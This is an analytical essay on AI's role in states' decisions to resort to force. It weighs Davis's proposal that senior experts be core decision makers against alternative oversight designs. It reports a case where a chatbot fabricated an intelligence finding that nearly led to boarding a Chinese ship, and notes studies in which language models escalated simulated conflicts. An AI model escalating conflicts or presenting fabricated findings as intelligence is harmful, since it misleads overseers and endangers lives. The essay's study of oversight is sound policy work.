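# Experts in the loop: who should decide when AI informs a decision to go to war

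## How states decide to go to war, and where AI enters

The resort to force is a state's decision to start a war or to use armed force against another state. Political leaders make this decision rarely, usually in a small group, and rely on information that other people have collected and interpreted. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of that collecting and interpreting. The sociologist Jenny L. Davis has proposed that whenever AI contributes to the decision, senior people with deep knowledge of the matter should be core decision makers. Judging that proposal requires knowing how governments make such decisions and where AI can affect them.

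### Starting a war and fighting one

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish the decision to start a war from decisions made during it. Jus ad bellum covers the legal and ethical rules on when a state may resort to force, and its main legal text is the Charter of the United Nations. Jus in bello covers how a state may fight. Its legal rules make up international humanitarian law, which protects civilians, among other things.

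Most public argument about military AI concerns the fighting, such as weapons that pick their own targets or software that recommends targets to officers. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, "war"* that this focus neglects the earlier decision about whether to go to war, and they want attention to move from the battlefield to the "war-room".

The American war with Iran shows how different the two kinds of decision are. President Donald Trump gave one order to begin. Within 24 hours of the opening strikes on 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces had hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on software from Palantir. A month later the count was 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A strike on the first day destroyed a girls' school in the city of Minab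 and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not released its own findings.

These are all uses of AI in fighting a war. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that the bigger question is whether faster and more numerous strikes lead to victory, and that the targeting systems do not address it. Somebody has to answer that question before the first strike, as part of deciding whether to go to war.

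### From the sensor to the head of government

Arrangements differ between countries, but the process is broadly similar. Governments collect information from satellites, radars, intercepted communications and human agents. Intelligence analysts then work out what it means, how sure they are, and whether a colleague's interpretation fits better. If they see danger, they issue a strategic warning to tell the government that the situation has changed in a way that matters to it. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) describes the analyst's goal as giving policymakers as long as possible to prepare a response, whether by deterrence, diplomacy or military measures. It also notes that analysts may misread a signal, trust a bad source, or never learn that a relevant source exists.

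Senior military officers use the assessment to judge what the adversary can do, how their own forces could respond, and what would probably happen next. Government lawyers advise on whether the state may lawfully use force. Diplomats advise on what the state could still try short of war and on how allies and rivals would react. The president, prime minister or cabinet then decides, in some countries with a vote in parliament.

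Each stage passes on less information than it received. A head of government reads a short paper and hears a briefing, but seldom sees the intercepts behind them. The advisers also rely on the same assessment. If the analysts have mistaken an exercise for an invasion, the general's options and the lawyer's opinion will both be based on that mistake, and agreement among the people around the table will look like independent confirmation.

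### The tests a war has to pass

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can also authorise force, for instance to stop mass atrocities. The just war tradition, a body of ethical principles debated for centuries, also sets tests for going to war. Four of them matter most here, and customary international law contains versions of two, necessity and proportionality.

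| Test | The question for a government | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Has someone attacked us or an ally, or are they about to? | What is happening now; if the attack has not yet come, also a forecast |
| Last resort (necessity) | Could anything less harmful than war achieve the aim? | A forecast of what talks, sanctions or waiting would bring |
| Proportionality | Would the harm of the war as a whole outweigh the good? | A forecast of the harm from fighting and from doing nothing |
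| Reasonable chance of success | Can the war achieve its aim? | A forecast of the fighting and of the enemy's response |

The last three always require a forecast. Just cause requires one when a state wants to strike before an expected attack, which lawyers call anticipatory self-defence. States and lawyers disagree about how far the law allows this. An AI forecast could matter most here, because a government that says "they were about to attack us" has to show why it thought so.

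A forecast alone does not settle any of these tests. A model might estimate how many people a war would kill, but deciding whether the aim is worth that many deaths requires a moral judgement, which data about past wars cannot provide.

### Prediction and diagnosis

Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, finds patterns in a large set of past cases and applies them to new ones. In decisions about war, it is used for prediction, which estimates what will probably happen, and diagnosis, which interprets a confusing set of signs to explain what is happening now. If tanks gather near a border, diagnosis addresses whether this is an exercise or preparation for an invasion, while prediction estimates how likely the tanks are to cross within a month. Each answer affects the other, so a model that classifies the build-up as an exercise will also give a low probability of attack.

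The available forecasting tools are less precise the further ahead they look. Balakrishnan and colleagues found models that score a country's political instability years ahead, others that forecast the result of an expected event, such as an election, months ahead, and others that predict where something will happen, such as a troop movement, days or weeks ahead. The long-range scores can be hard to use, because a minister learns very little from a forecast that Denmark looks stable over the next two years and Niger does not.

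Two difficulties affect all of these tools. First, wars between states are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from, and much of the data about them is patchy. Weather forecasters have an easier task, because even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that they have measured many times. Second, a war may depend on what one leader decides, perhaps on impulse and perhaps while hiding it from everyone. Adversaries also lie, and *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) quotes Zachery Tyson Brown, a former American defence intelligence officer, who compares the analyst's work to a jigsaw puzzle in which somebody keeps stealing pieces and slipping in others from a different puzzle.

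### Two routes, and where the human stands

Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI can enter the resort to force. A decision-support system gives people predictions, diagnoses or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. It can be used at any stage, from an analyst sorting satellite images to a staff officer comparing options. An automated self-defence system may respond to an apparent attack without a human decision at that moment. For example, software could strike back at the source of a cyber attack, or armed drones from two rival navies could meet at sea and react to each other. Such an encounter between drones could start a war that nobody had chosen.

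Military writers describe the human role with three phrases:

- With a human *in the loop*, nothing happens until a person approves it.
- With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human *out of the loop*, the system acts and no person is in a position to approve or stop it.

Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition. Automated self-defence puts the human on the loop or out of it, and in practice there may be no difference between the two, because a supervisor with two seconds to stop a missile battery can hardly supervise it. None of the three phrases specifies who the human is or how much that person understands, so a tired junior officer pressing "approve" counts as a human in the loop. Davis's proposal, which she calls the expert-in-the-loop, addresses this omission.

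### Two early trials

People who expect AI to inform decisions about war usually cite the same two examples. The first is Raven Sentry, a system for forecasting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, which intelligence officers in an American special forces unit worked on with Silicon Valley contractors between 2019 and 2021. They trained a neural network, a kind of machine-learning program loosely modelled on the brain, to connect records of past violence with open sources such as weather data, social media posts, news reports and commercial satellite images. The Economist reported in 2024 that the system could predict the time, place and death toll of attacks with 70 per cent accuracy.

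That result is interesting, but it is about a different problem. The Taliban attacked often, so the network had many examples, and the United States was already at war with them. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, which matters far more when the event is rare. In an invented example, a system watches 1,000 tense situations, of which five will turn into an attack within the month. It catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 995, which is about 50. It has classified roughly 95 per cent of the situations correctly, but only four of its roughly 54 alarms are real. A government that treated each alarm as grounds for striking first would nearly always be attacking someone who had no plan to attack.

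The other example is closer to the resort to force. Rhombus Power, a Californian company that sells forecasts to governments, says it foresaw Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, and one of its advisers, the retired general Stanley McChrystal, wrote in Foreign Policy in 2023 that its models had predicted the war four months ahead and, about four weeks ahead, had estimated the start "almost to the day". Bajak reported that Rhombus made the earlier forecast with 80 per cent certainty for an American government client. The system draws on more than 5,000 streams of open data in 250 languages.

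This account comes from the company that makes the product and has an interest in selling it. Even if it is accurate, one forecast is weak evidence. An estimate of 80 per cent allows for a one in five chance of peace, so it would not have been refuted if Russia had not invaded. A long record of forecasts, scored by an outsider, would be better evidence. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical commentary in The New Republic, reports about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 proved accurate, or 78 per cent. But that total mixes easy predictions with hard ones, and it does not show how the system did on the handful that could have led to war.

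Balakrishnan and colleagues cite both systems as signs of what AI could offer. But they concluded in April 2025 that no system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, and that analysts should treat a model's output as one more piece of data, not as finished intelligence. They expected better models to change this picture within a few years, but two obstacles to prediction, the rarity of wars and the secrecy of leaders, will remain even as models improve.

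### What governments are known to do now

In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (June 2024), Erskine and Miller described AI's effect on decisions to start wars as limited and indirect. In their January 2026 article, they still describe it as indirect, through intelligence collection and analysis, but they consider a more direct role imminent and inevitable. The news of 2026 mostly fits their description of an indirect role, with analysts using AI in work that informs national decisions.

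By 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tool that summarises open-source material and answers questions about it. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in writing it. Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would help to draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's standards, and he insisted that they would not do the analysts' thinking. That separation may be hard to maintain if AI helps to draft the key judgements, which are the part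 of a report that a busy minister reads.

There is less public evidence further up the chain. The US Air Force has given Rhombus a $200 million contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making", and defence contractors have advertised for engineers to bring AI into Strategic Command, which operates the American nuclear arsenal, as The New Republic found. Contracts and job adverts show what an organisation means to build, but they are poor evidence of what a president sees during a crisis. Linda Weissgold, who ran analysis at the CIA until 2023, told Bajak she doubted that any president would accept an intelligence service saying "I don't know, the black box just told me so".

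A president may not be told that a black-box AI system helped produce the intelligence behind a decision. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces in the Middle East had come close to boarding a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and produced the false finding that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other and circulated within the military.

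The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the episode "almost started a war", and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions. The details may therefore change. If the account is right, AI was used only for decision support, with a human in the loop at every step, and armed personnel were still preparing to board the ship based on that support. Aircraft were already in the air by the time officials called the operation off, after going back to the underlying intelligence.

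## The case for making experts core decision makers

Davis, a professor of sociology at Vanderbilt University, made her argument for experts in a 2024 article, *Elevating humanism in high-stakes automation*, and turned it into a short policy brief for governments. The brief is part of Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of recommendations for the Australian Department of Defence, which funded the research. The Australian National University sent a shorter version to the UN Secretary-General.

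### What Davis proposes

Davis describes the expert-in-the-loop as an organisational structure, so a government's rules would have to make high-level experts "core decision makers" whenever AI contributes to the decision. Inviting them to occasional meetings would not be enough. Her examples of such experts are high-ranking officers and intelligence specialists.

She also recommends that governments prohibit the automation of resort-to-force decisions. She wants them to give senior experts mandatory basic technical training, so that they understand how AI arrives at its outputs, and to keep training these experts in their own subjects and assess whether they are still good at them.

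The ban would achieve little without the experts, because a president who approves a machine's recommendation after ten seconds has not formally automated the decision. Erskine and Miller fear that, with nuclear weapons, a leader could remain in the loop but merely endorse outputs that no leader can understand or audit. American policy has a similar gap because the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy does not cover decision-support systems. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame the lack of scrutiny of these systems on a flawed presumption that software preserves human judgement as long as it only shapes the decision.

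Experts would get worse without practice. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, warns that officers who depend too much on AI may lose the ability to analyse a situation for themselves. It also describes a safeguard that Australian artillery units already use, in which a computer calculates firing data but someone must check the result by hand against maps before the guns fire. That works because the calculation has a right answer, whereas an officer judging whether a neighbour will invade may wait years to learn if the judgement was correct. Davis's brief leaves open what the assessment of experts would measure.

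### The argument, step by step

Davis's reasoning fits into five premises:

1. AI increases the volume of information, the speed of action and the scale of effects.
2. More information calls for interpretation, faster action calls for deliberation, and larger effects call for foresight about what could happen.
3. In decisions about war, people need domain expertise to do these things well.
4. Neither an AI system acting alone nor a technician overseeing one can supply that expertise.
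5. The people who have it should share in the decision itself.

She states most of this argument almost outright but leaves the last premise implicit. Without it, someone could accept everything else and conclude only that leaders should listen to good advice.

AI clearly increases the volume of information analysts have to work with. Its effect on how much reaches leaders is less certain, because AI also summarises, and much of the interpretation may already have happened by the time a senior expert sees the result.

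*Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), an article in the journal of the United Service Institution of India, describes how AI-enabled systems could keep a rare but disastrous possibility from reaching the commander. These systems rank their outputs by confidence, relevance and fit with what the user seems to want, and such a possibility scores badly on all of this combined. This is an argument about how the software works, not a measured result, but it exposes a weakness in the proposal to make experts core decision makers. Experts in cabinet can interpret only the outputs that reach them, so experts would also have to influence the ranking, much earlier in the process.

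**Speed.** Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing about military operations, say that decision-support systems increase the pace of decisions and produce recommendations that people struggle to verify under time pressure. When the decision is whether to start a war, such systems could leave people with either more time or less. If Rhombus Power did foresee the invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, its customer gained time to think. An automated response to a cyber attack might leave no time to think.

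Davis treats speed as a reason to involve experts. When a system pushes towards quick action, someone has to ask whether the action is wise, and the less time there is, the more it helps to know the subject already. Critics see speed as a reason against involving them. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, a commentary on the use of force in war from West Point's Modern War Institute, calls real-time human override "structurally fragile" because operators have the same information gaps as the machine and can process far less data.

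Davis is arguing about what a good decision requires, while the critics are arguing about what people can manage in the time available, so both could be right. In that case, some systems would require deliberation that nobody can provide. Davis's ban on automated decisions would then matter a great deal, because it would stop a state from building a system that takes away its experts' time. But the ban binds only the state that adopts it, and that state cannot control how soon an adversary's missiles arrive.

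Decisions to go to war have always had enormous effects, but AI may increase their scale because more happens before anyone can reconsider, as on the first day of the war with Iran. One widely used system can also spread the same mistake to many offices at once.

Davis uses "scale" to mean the size of a decision's effects, while critics often use it to mean the number of decisions, which could overwhelm a small group of experts. A single decision that could kill a hundred thousand people is a good use of a few experts' time, but ten thousand small decisions are not. Her argument is strongest where decisions are few and large, as the decision to start a war usually is.

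Large effects call for foresight, but expertise may not provide enough of it. Renic, a just war scholar at the University of New South Wales, examines the tests that seem best suited to AI, such as whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success and whether a limited use of force will escalate. He finds optimism about AI largely misplaced and asks decision makers to develop a "tragic sensibility", which includes accepting that foresight has limits and uncertainty is permanent. Thirty years' experience may teach a general to accept this, but it may instead teach them to sound certain. Davis's third premise therefore depends on experts who know the limits of their knowledge.

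### One warning, two kinds of check

Davis calls it "technicians-in-the-loop" when the people overseeing the AI have mainly technical skills. An organisation might naturally end up with this arrangement because the software is complicated and it already has people who can run it. A hypothetical warning shows what these people would catch and what they would miss.

Suppose a government's decision-support system estimates an 82 per cent probability that a neighbouring state will attack within ten days. Four signs contribute most to the estimate.

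| Sign | A technician would ask | A regional specialist would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images show twice as many military vehicles near the border as last month | Did a sharper camera come into service, so that the software now counts vehicles it used to miss? | Does the army gather here every autumn, and are these the units that would lead an invasion? |
| The neighbour has called up 30,000 reservists | Did two news feeds report the same call-up, and did the system count it twice? | Did a new law make reserve training compulsory this year? |
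| Field hospitals have received blood supplies | How often did this sign precede an attack in the training data, and how often did nothing follow? | Blood spoils, so would this army move it for an exercise? |
| State television has begun to call the border region "stolen land" | Does the translation software cope with the local dialect? | Is an election coming, and did the president talk like this before the last one? |

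The technician confirms that there was a new camera. With the vehicle count corrected, the system lowers its estimate to 60 per cent. The specialist finds that the new law explains the reservists but not the blood.

The specialist then points out that three weeks earlier the government had moved missiles to its own side of the border, so the neighbour may be preparing because it expects an attack. The table includes none of this. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, two international relations scholars who contributed a brief to Erskine's report, call this awareness "security dilemma sensibility". It means being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and that one's own actions helped cause that fear. If so, the sensible response may be to move the missiles back, since a strike would confirm what the neighbour feared. Correcting the 60 per cent estimate would not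 reveal this option, because the probability of an attack does not include what would make the attack less likely.

*Help Wanted*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a simpler example from the battlefield. An algorithm recognises enemy tanks very accurately because its developers trained it on Russian ones. In one operation, however, a member of the American coalition is using Russian tanks, which the algorithm could mistake for the enemy's. An officer who knew the allies' equipment would switch the algorithm off, but a technician who checked only the mathematics would approve it because the mathematics is correct.

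These examples support Davis on who should judge a warning, but they also show that the specialist needs the technician. Without the discovery about the camera, the specialist would have spent the afternoon looking for a political explanation for vehicles that had been there all along. CSIS wants tools that combine the knowledge of AI experts and domain experts, and Davis's plan to give senior experts basic technical training partly serves that aim. A short course would probably teach a general to ask whether anything about the sensors had changed, but it would not teach them how to trace the warning to the camera.

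Militaries have started to create jobs in which this distinction will matter. Trials under AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, introduced an "AI officer" to supervise algorithmic decisions, according to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*. This is close to what Davis wants if the officer checks the system and passes the result to someone who knows the adversary, but an officer who gives the final approval before action is a technician-in-the-loop.

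*Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion* (Maoz, 2026) raises a more radical objection to both kinds of overseer. It argues that nobody really understands the inner workings of AI, so people who supervise it are "flying blind". This is a bigger problem for the technician, whose main qualification is understanding the machine. A regional specialist can check a conclusion against the facts on the ground without knowing how the machine reached it, much as a doctor can doubt a laboratory result that does not fit the patient. But this check fails when the system relies on a pattern across thousands of data streams that no specialist has studied. The specialist must then trust the system or ignore it, and knowledge of the region is little help in choosing.

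### Why not leave it to the machine?

Full automation, in Davis's sense, means relying on AI both to make a decision and to carry it out. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) offers one reason to reject it. Successful commercial AI benefits from favourable institutions that may be missing in war. A bank that automates loans knows what counts as a default, sees thousands of them, and can take a dishonest borrower to court. A state facing a possible attack has none of these advantages. AI has become far more capable since 2023, but that does not give states a court to turn to or a large number of comparable wars to learn from.

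Writing for War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras ask whether an AI programmed to minimise human risk might make more compassionate decisions about nuclear weapons than a leader with AI assistance. It might, because leaders get angry, tired and frightened of looking weak. But somebody first has to decide whose risk the system should minimise, and how to weigh a city at home against a city abroad. A system that simply minimised deaths might surrender to any sufficiently ruthless threat. The programmers, or whoever instructs them, would have made the moral decision months before the crisis, without knowing anything about it.

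Contributors to Erskine's report differ on whether better machines could justify automation. The law professor Ashley Deeks recommends that states not replace humans with machines unless the machines are more accurate, partly because adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Davis's ban makes no exception for more accurate machines. The disagreement is about whether the problem with automated war is that machines make mistakes, which engineers could reduce, or that people ought to answer for a decision to kill, however accurate the machines are.

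The ban also needs a clear boundary. Warships already carry close-in defences that detect and shoot down incoming missiles at machine speed, within limits that people authorised beforehand. Few would call this a decision to go to war, but a system that also fired at the ship or airfield that launched the missile would be much closer to one. Davis's recommendation is short and does not specify where between these two cases the ban begins.

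### Responsibility and false certainty

Better checking of warnings would still leave two dangers that Erskine described in *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024). She thinks decision-support systems could make states less likely to follow the norms that restrain them from going to war, even if every system works as intended.

She calls one of these dangers the risk of misplaced responsibility, the illusion that an AI tool can replace people as the responsible agent. A minister who tells parliament that "the system assessed the threat as imminent" has begun to treat the software as if it could take the blame. Erskine and Miller think chatbots make this mistake more tempting, because chatbots imitate deliberation so well that leaders may take their outputs for reasoned or even ethical judgements.

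The other risk is predicted permissibility, in which a system inserts "unwarranted certainty and singularity" into a complicated judgement about whether a war is allowed. In the invented warning, no attack has taken place, but "82 per cent within ten days" sounds like a just cause. The figure doesn't measure whether talks could prevent an attack, and the warning leaves out several other explanations of the same signs.

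Experts could help most by countering the false certainty. A specialist who says "this could be an invasion, an election campaign or a reaction to our missiles" gives a leader three possibilities to consider instead of one. But *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute in London, suggests that AI support for high-level choices makes them look more like science than art and favours what people can quantify over what they cannot. A leader will often trust an AI's estimate of 82 per cent over an adviser's hunch about an election. This is the best argument for Davis's unstated premise that experts should share in the decision, because a leader can ignore an adviser's doubts more easily than those of someone whose agreement is necessary.

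But the same authority could make matters worse. Once a respected general has endorsed the 82 per cent, it looks more certain than it did when it came from a computer, even if the general added no information. Experiments could show how often experts defer to machines in this way.

The effect on responsibility is harder to predict. A named officer who must explain a judgement in words can less easily blame the software. But adding people also makes it easier to shift blame. The president can say that the experts agreed, and the experts can say that they relied on the system. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where human operators absorb the blame for outcomes they had little control over. A senior expert who has twenty minutes to approve a warning from an opaque system could end up in that position.

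Erskine's remedies do not depend on experts holding power. She wants leaders to learn that the outputs are "data-driven guesses", designers to stop making the systems seem human, and states to agree on additional duties governing when and how to use AI in these decisions. She also wants governments to state explicitly that responsibility remains with political and military leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies. Davis's structure is compatible with all of these remedies, provided it records who decided what.

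### Who is an expert, and what may they decide?

Davis names high-ranking officers and intelligence specialists only as examples, but both groups mainly know about adversaries and armed force. Applying the tests for going to war also requires the knowledge of diplomats and lawyers. A panel of generals and intelligence chiefs could be very expert and still include nobody whose career depended on avoiding wars.

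Seniority is also an unreliable sign of knowledge. The person who best understands a border dispute may be a mid-ranking analyst who has studied it for twenty years, while the general above them may have been promoted for managing supplies well. If "high-level" refers to rank, the general would get the role under Davis's structure. If it refers to depth of knowledge, the government would need a way to find the right analyst during each crisis, probably a different one each time.

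Military writers also argue that knowledge of war is no longer enough. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* describes military expertise as moving towards "dual competence", in which officers keep their strategic and ethical understanding and add deep familiarity with technology. Davis asks only for basic technical training. More people would meet her standard, but they would depend more on technicians.

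The phrase "core decision maker" is even vaguer, and the proposal's effect depends heavily on how a government reads it. If it means giving advice, many governments could say they already comply, since generals and intelligence chiefs routinely brief leaders before a war. Only the guaranteed place and the training would be new. Giving experts a vote would go much further, but it requires a body that votes. In the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so an expert's vote on that decision would have no effect unless the law changed. A vote or a veto would also give unelected people some of the authority that democracies normally reserve for elected officials.

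A veto over the war itself would suit anyone who mainly fears wars based on bad predictions, because experts could stop a war but not start one. It could also stop a state from defending itself against a real attack. A narrower veto would apply only to the evidence. A qualified expert would have to trace each AI-assisted warning back to the original intelligence and accept it before it could reach the head of government or support a case for war. An expert with that power might have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off. The president could still go to war for other reasons, but could not cite a warning the expert had rejected.

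## Organisational designs and what power they give experts

Someone must have the power to reject bad evidence and a position from which to use it. Erskine's report contains several proposals for arranging this. Only Davis would include senior experts among the decision makers. Other contributors would set up an advisory body, strengthen the role of the people who install the software, create a team to challenge its outputs, or write rules for everyone who uses it. These designs affect what the decision makers see and which tools they use.

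### Senior experts at the decision

Whenever AI contributed to a warning, Davis's experts would join the head of government, question the evidence and the options, and take part in the decision.

But this design works only if somebody knows that AI contributed. The false report about the Chinese ship looked like ordinary intelligence by the time it circulated, so nobody would have known to call the experts. Analysts would therefore have to label AI-assisted work, and every official who later summarises that work would have to keep the label.

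The experts may also face several AI systems at once. Erskine and Miller point out that the American intelligence agencies often behave as rivals and will probably each develop their own systems. A president could then receive conflicting AI assessments, or a single text limited to what all the agencies could accept. The conflicting assessments would be more useful to an expert because they show where the evidence is weak. But somebody would have to show them to the expert, and an agency has little reason to volunteer an assessment that makes it look wrong.

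### Kennedy's Executive Committee

The best-known example of advisers helping a leader decide whether to use force long predates these systems. On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He called together a group of advisers, and six days later he formally established it as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm.

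Kennedy chaired the committee, which had twelve other regular members. They included the vice-president, the secretaries of state, defence and the Treasury, the director of the CIA, and the president's brother Robert, who was attorney general. Most were there because of their office or because Kennedy trusted them. The two who came closest to Davis's idea of a domain expert were General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Llewellyn Thompson, who had been ambassador in Moscow until that summer and knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, personally.

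On the first day the discussion centred on air strikes, and Kennedy expected to bomb at least the missile sites. That evening Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised the idea of a naval blockade to keep out more weapons. Over the next few days some advisers argued that a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor, and that Khrushchev might retaliate against West Berlin.

On 19 October the advisers split into two groups, one to write the case for a blockade and the other the case for air strikes. Each group also drafted a speech for the president and worked out what would happen next. The groups then exchanged papers, criticised them and returned them for revision. Kennedy was away campaigning that day and had missed some earlier meetings too. His brother later recalled that people argued more freely when the president was absent.

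Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October. The next day the head of the Air Force's Tactical Air Command told him that even a large air strike was not certain to destroy every missile.

ExComm could not bind Kennedy, and this may have prevented a war. On 19 October the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior military officers, urged him to attack. Davis names people like them as examples of experts, and a rule that gave them the deciding votes could have led to the bombing of Cuba. None of the Americans involved knew that Soviet forces on the island already had tactical nuclear warheads, which they might have used against an invasion.

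Thompson's knowledge mattered most on 27 October, when Kennedy doubted that he could get the missiles out of Cuba without publicly giving up American missiles in Turkey. Thompson openly disagreed. He thought Khrushchev might settle for an American promise not to invade, which would let him say that he had saved Cuba. Kennedy offered the promise.

That evening, Kennedy also met a smaller group, which included Thompson. They agreed that Robert Kennedy would privately tell the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed too. They did not tell the rest of ExComm. A leader who finds the official group too large or too likely to leak can take the decision to a different group, so a guaranteed seat on a committee gives an expert less power than it appears to.

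ExComm is only one case, and its members had six days before they had to say anything in public. Still, its method may be easier to copy than its membership. If an AI system recommended a strike, one group could write the best case for the strike and another the best case for an alternative. Each group could then criticise the other's paper before the leader expressed a preference.

### An oversight body and proxy responsibility

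Mitja Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* examines who is responsible for a decision that AI helped to make. The software cannot be responsible, because it is not a moral agent. Programmers, analysts, officers and ministers all contributed, and the system's opacity makes it hard to tell whose contribution mattered. Philosophers call this the "problem of many hands". An earlier conference paper, *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), calls it ethically unacceptable for a state to use lethal violence when nobody is responsible for any wrongdoing.

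Her solution is proxy responsibility, in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another that cannot be responsible for them itself. A dog's owner is similarly responsible when the dog bites a neighbour, because the owner chose to keep the dog and could have put it on a lead. A named official could accept responsibility for a system's outputs before anyone used them.

Sienknecht argues that an AI oversight body would create the conditions for assigning this responsibility to individuals. In Erskine's report, Sienknecht describes its members as experts from civil society, law, ethics and technology, together with developers, decision makers and the people who install the systems. The body would stand alongside other parts of the military organisation, with strong links to political, legal and economic institutions. It would advise the groups involved in a decision to use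 force. She also sees it as a form of democratic oversight.

The body could do much of this work in peacetime. It could examine a warning system, record what the system is fit for and which official answers for it, and tell ministers which of the system's outputs to distrust. In a crisis, it could advise on whether the system is fit for the situation, and there would at least be a record if a minister ignored that advice.

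If the body only advises, however, members who took on proxy responsibility might have to answer for a war they had advised against. A dog's owner seems a fair person to blame for what the dog does because the owner controls it, but an adviser has no such control over the AI system. It would be fairer to give the responsibility to the minister or commander who can refuse to use the system, and to have the body make sure that this person knows what they have accepted.

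An oversight body for war could also make it less clear who is accountable for the consequences of using AI, as can happen when a group shares responsibility for it in an ordinary organisation. A commentary in Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, notes that committees usually exist to deliberate and recommend, and that their members have full-time jobs as well.

The members may also have conflicts of interest. Developers know where the software is weak but may want the government to keep buying it, and decision makers would be overseeing tools they had asked for. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, two engineers who also contributed to Erskine's report, suggest that governments might set up an independent regulator to check that experts have assessed the risks properly, citing how states control other hazardous technologies such as nuclear power. A regulator that could keep an unsafe system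 out of service would have real power, and would use it months before a crisis.

### Integrators

After a government approves an AI system, people have to connect it to secure networks, decide what appears on a general's screen and teach the general how to read it. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) calls these people integrators. They include project managers, systems engineers, lawyers and specialists in how people use software. They work between developers, who often know little about politics or war, and users, who often know little about AI.

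Ideally, the experts start before the software exists, by telling ministers what is feasible and developers what ministers need. They then help choose the data and test the model, and they fit it into the existing process so that its outputs complement other intelligence. They also train the users, maintain the system and plan for shutting it down.

People tend to notice integrators only when they are missing. In March 2025 senior American officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss an imminent attack in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist. The app's encryption worked, but the mistake happened because one official's phone had saved the journalist's number under someone else's name after an automatic contact suggestion. Müller and colleagues have no doubt that well-trained integrators would have spotted this kind of risk. An integrator might also have prevented the false report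 about the Chinese ship, for example by setting up the software to make analysts open the original intercept before issuing a report based on it.

Müller and colleagues consider a hypothetical government that wants to use an off-the-shelf language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in decisions about war. An integrator would first ask whether anyone can do this responsibly, since early studies found that such models could suddenly escalate a simulated conflict further than people would. The best option might be to keep the current process, without a language model.

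If the government went ahead, the integrator could:

- record everything that goes into the model and comes out of it;
- build a separate system to compare its advice with the state's legal and military doctrine;
- require several people to verify its advice independently before an attack based on it;
- install a central switch to turn it off.

An integrator's power differs from a general's because it affects every decision people make with the system, whereas a general can argue about one decision. For example, an integrator who requires two people to approve a warning gives each of them something like a veto, perhaps years before they use it.

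But integrators rank far below the people they serve. Müller and colleagues warn that a powerful user can override their decisions or dismiss those on temporary contracts, and that staff who know this may keep quiet about risks. A minister who finds the safe version tiresome may secretly use the public one. Müller and colleagues compare this with Congress buying Abrams tanks that the US Army did not want. They recommend treating integrators' posts as safety-critical, with contracts and standing to match.

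Integrators also get very little feedback. A company can compare two versions of a screen by showing them to thousands of customers, but only a handful of people ever decide on a war. A mistake may be impossible to prove. If a state strikes first because its software classified troop movements as preparation for an invasion, nobody can find out whether the invasion would have happened.

### A standing challenge function

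Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor at the University of Tokyo, wants governments to set up a "challenge function", meaning people whose job is to dispute what analysts and AI produce together. In his contribution to Erskine's report, he suggests placing it within Australia's net assessment staff, who compare the country's military position with that of possible adversaries. He wants questioning to be routine before a crisis, because a government is unlikely to start doing it during one.

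A team that challenges the analysis would work between the analysts and the decision makers. It would receive the AI output, the analysts' interpretation and preferably the underlying evidence. It could look for other explanations, point out missing information or play the adversary in an exercise (known in militaries as red teaming). Its members might be officials or outsiders. The team could not block a decision, but it could ensure that a leader read the best argument against a warning along with the warning.

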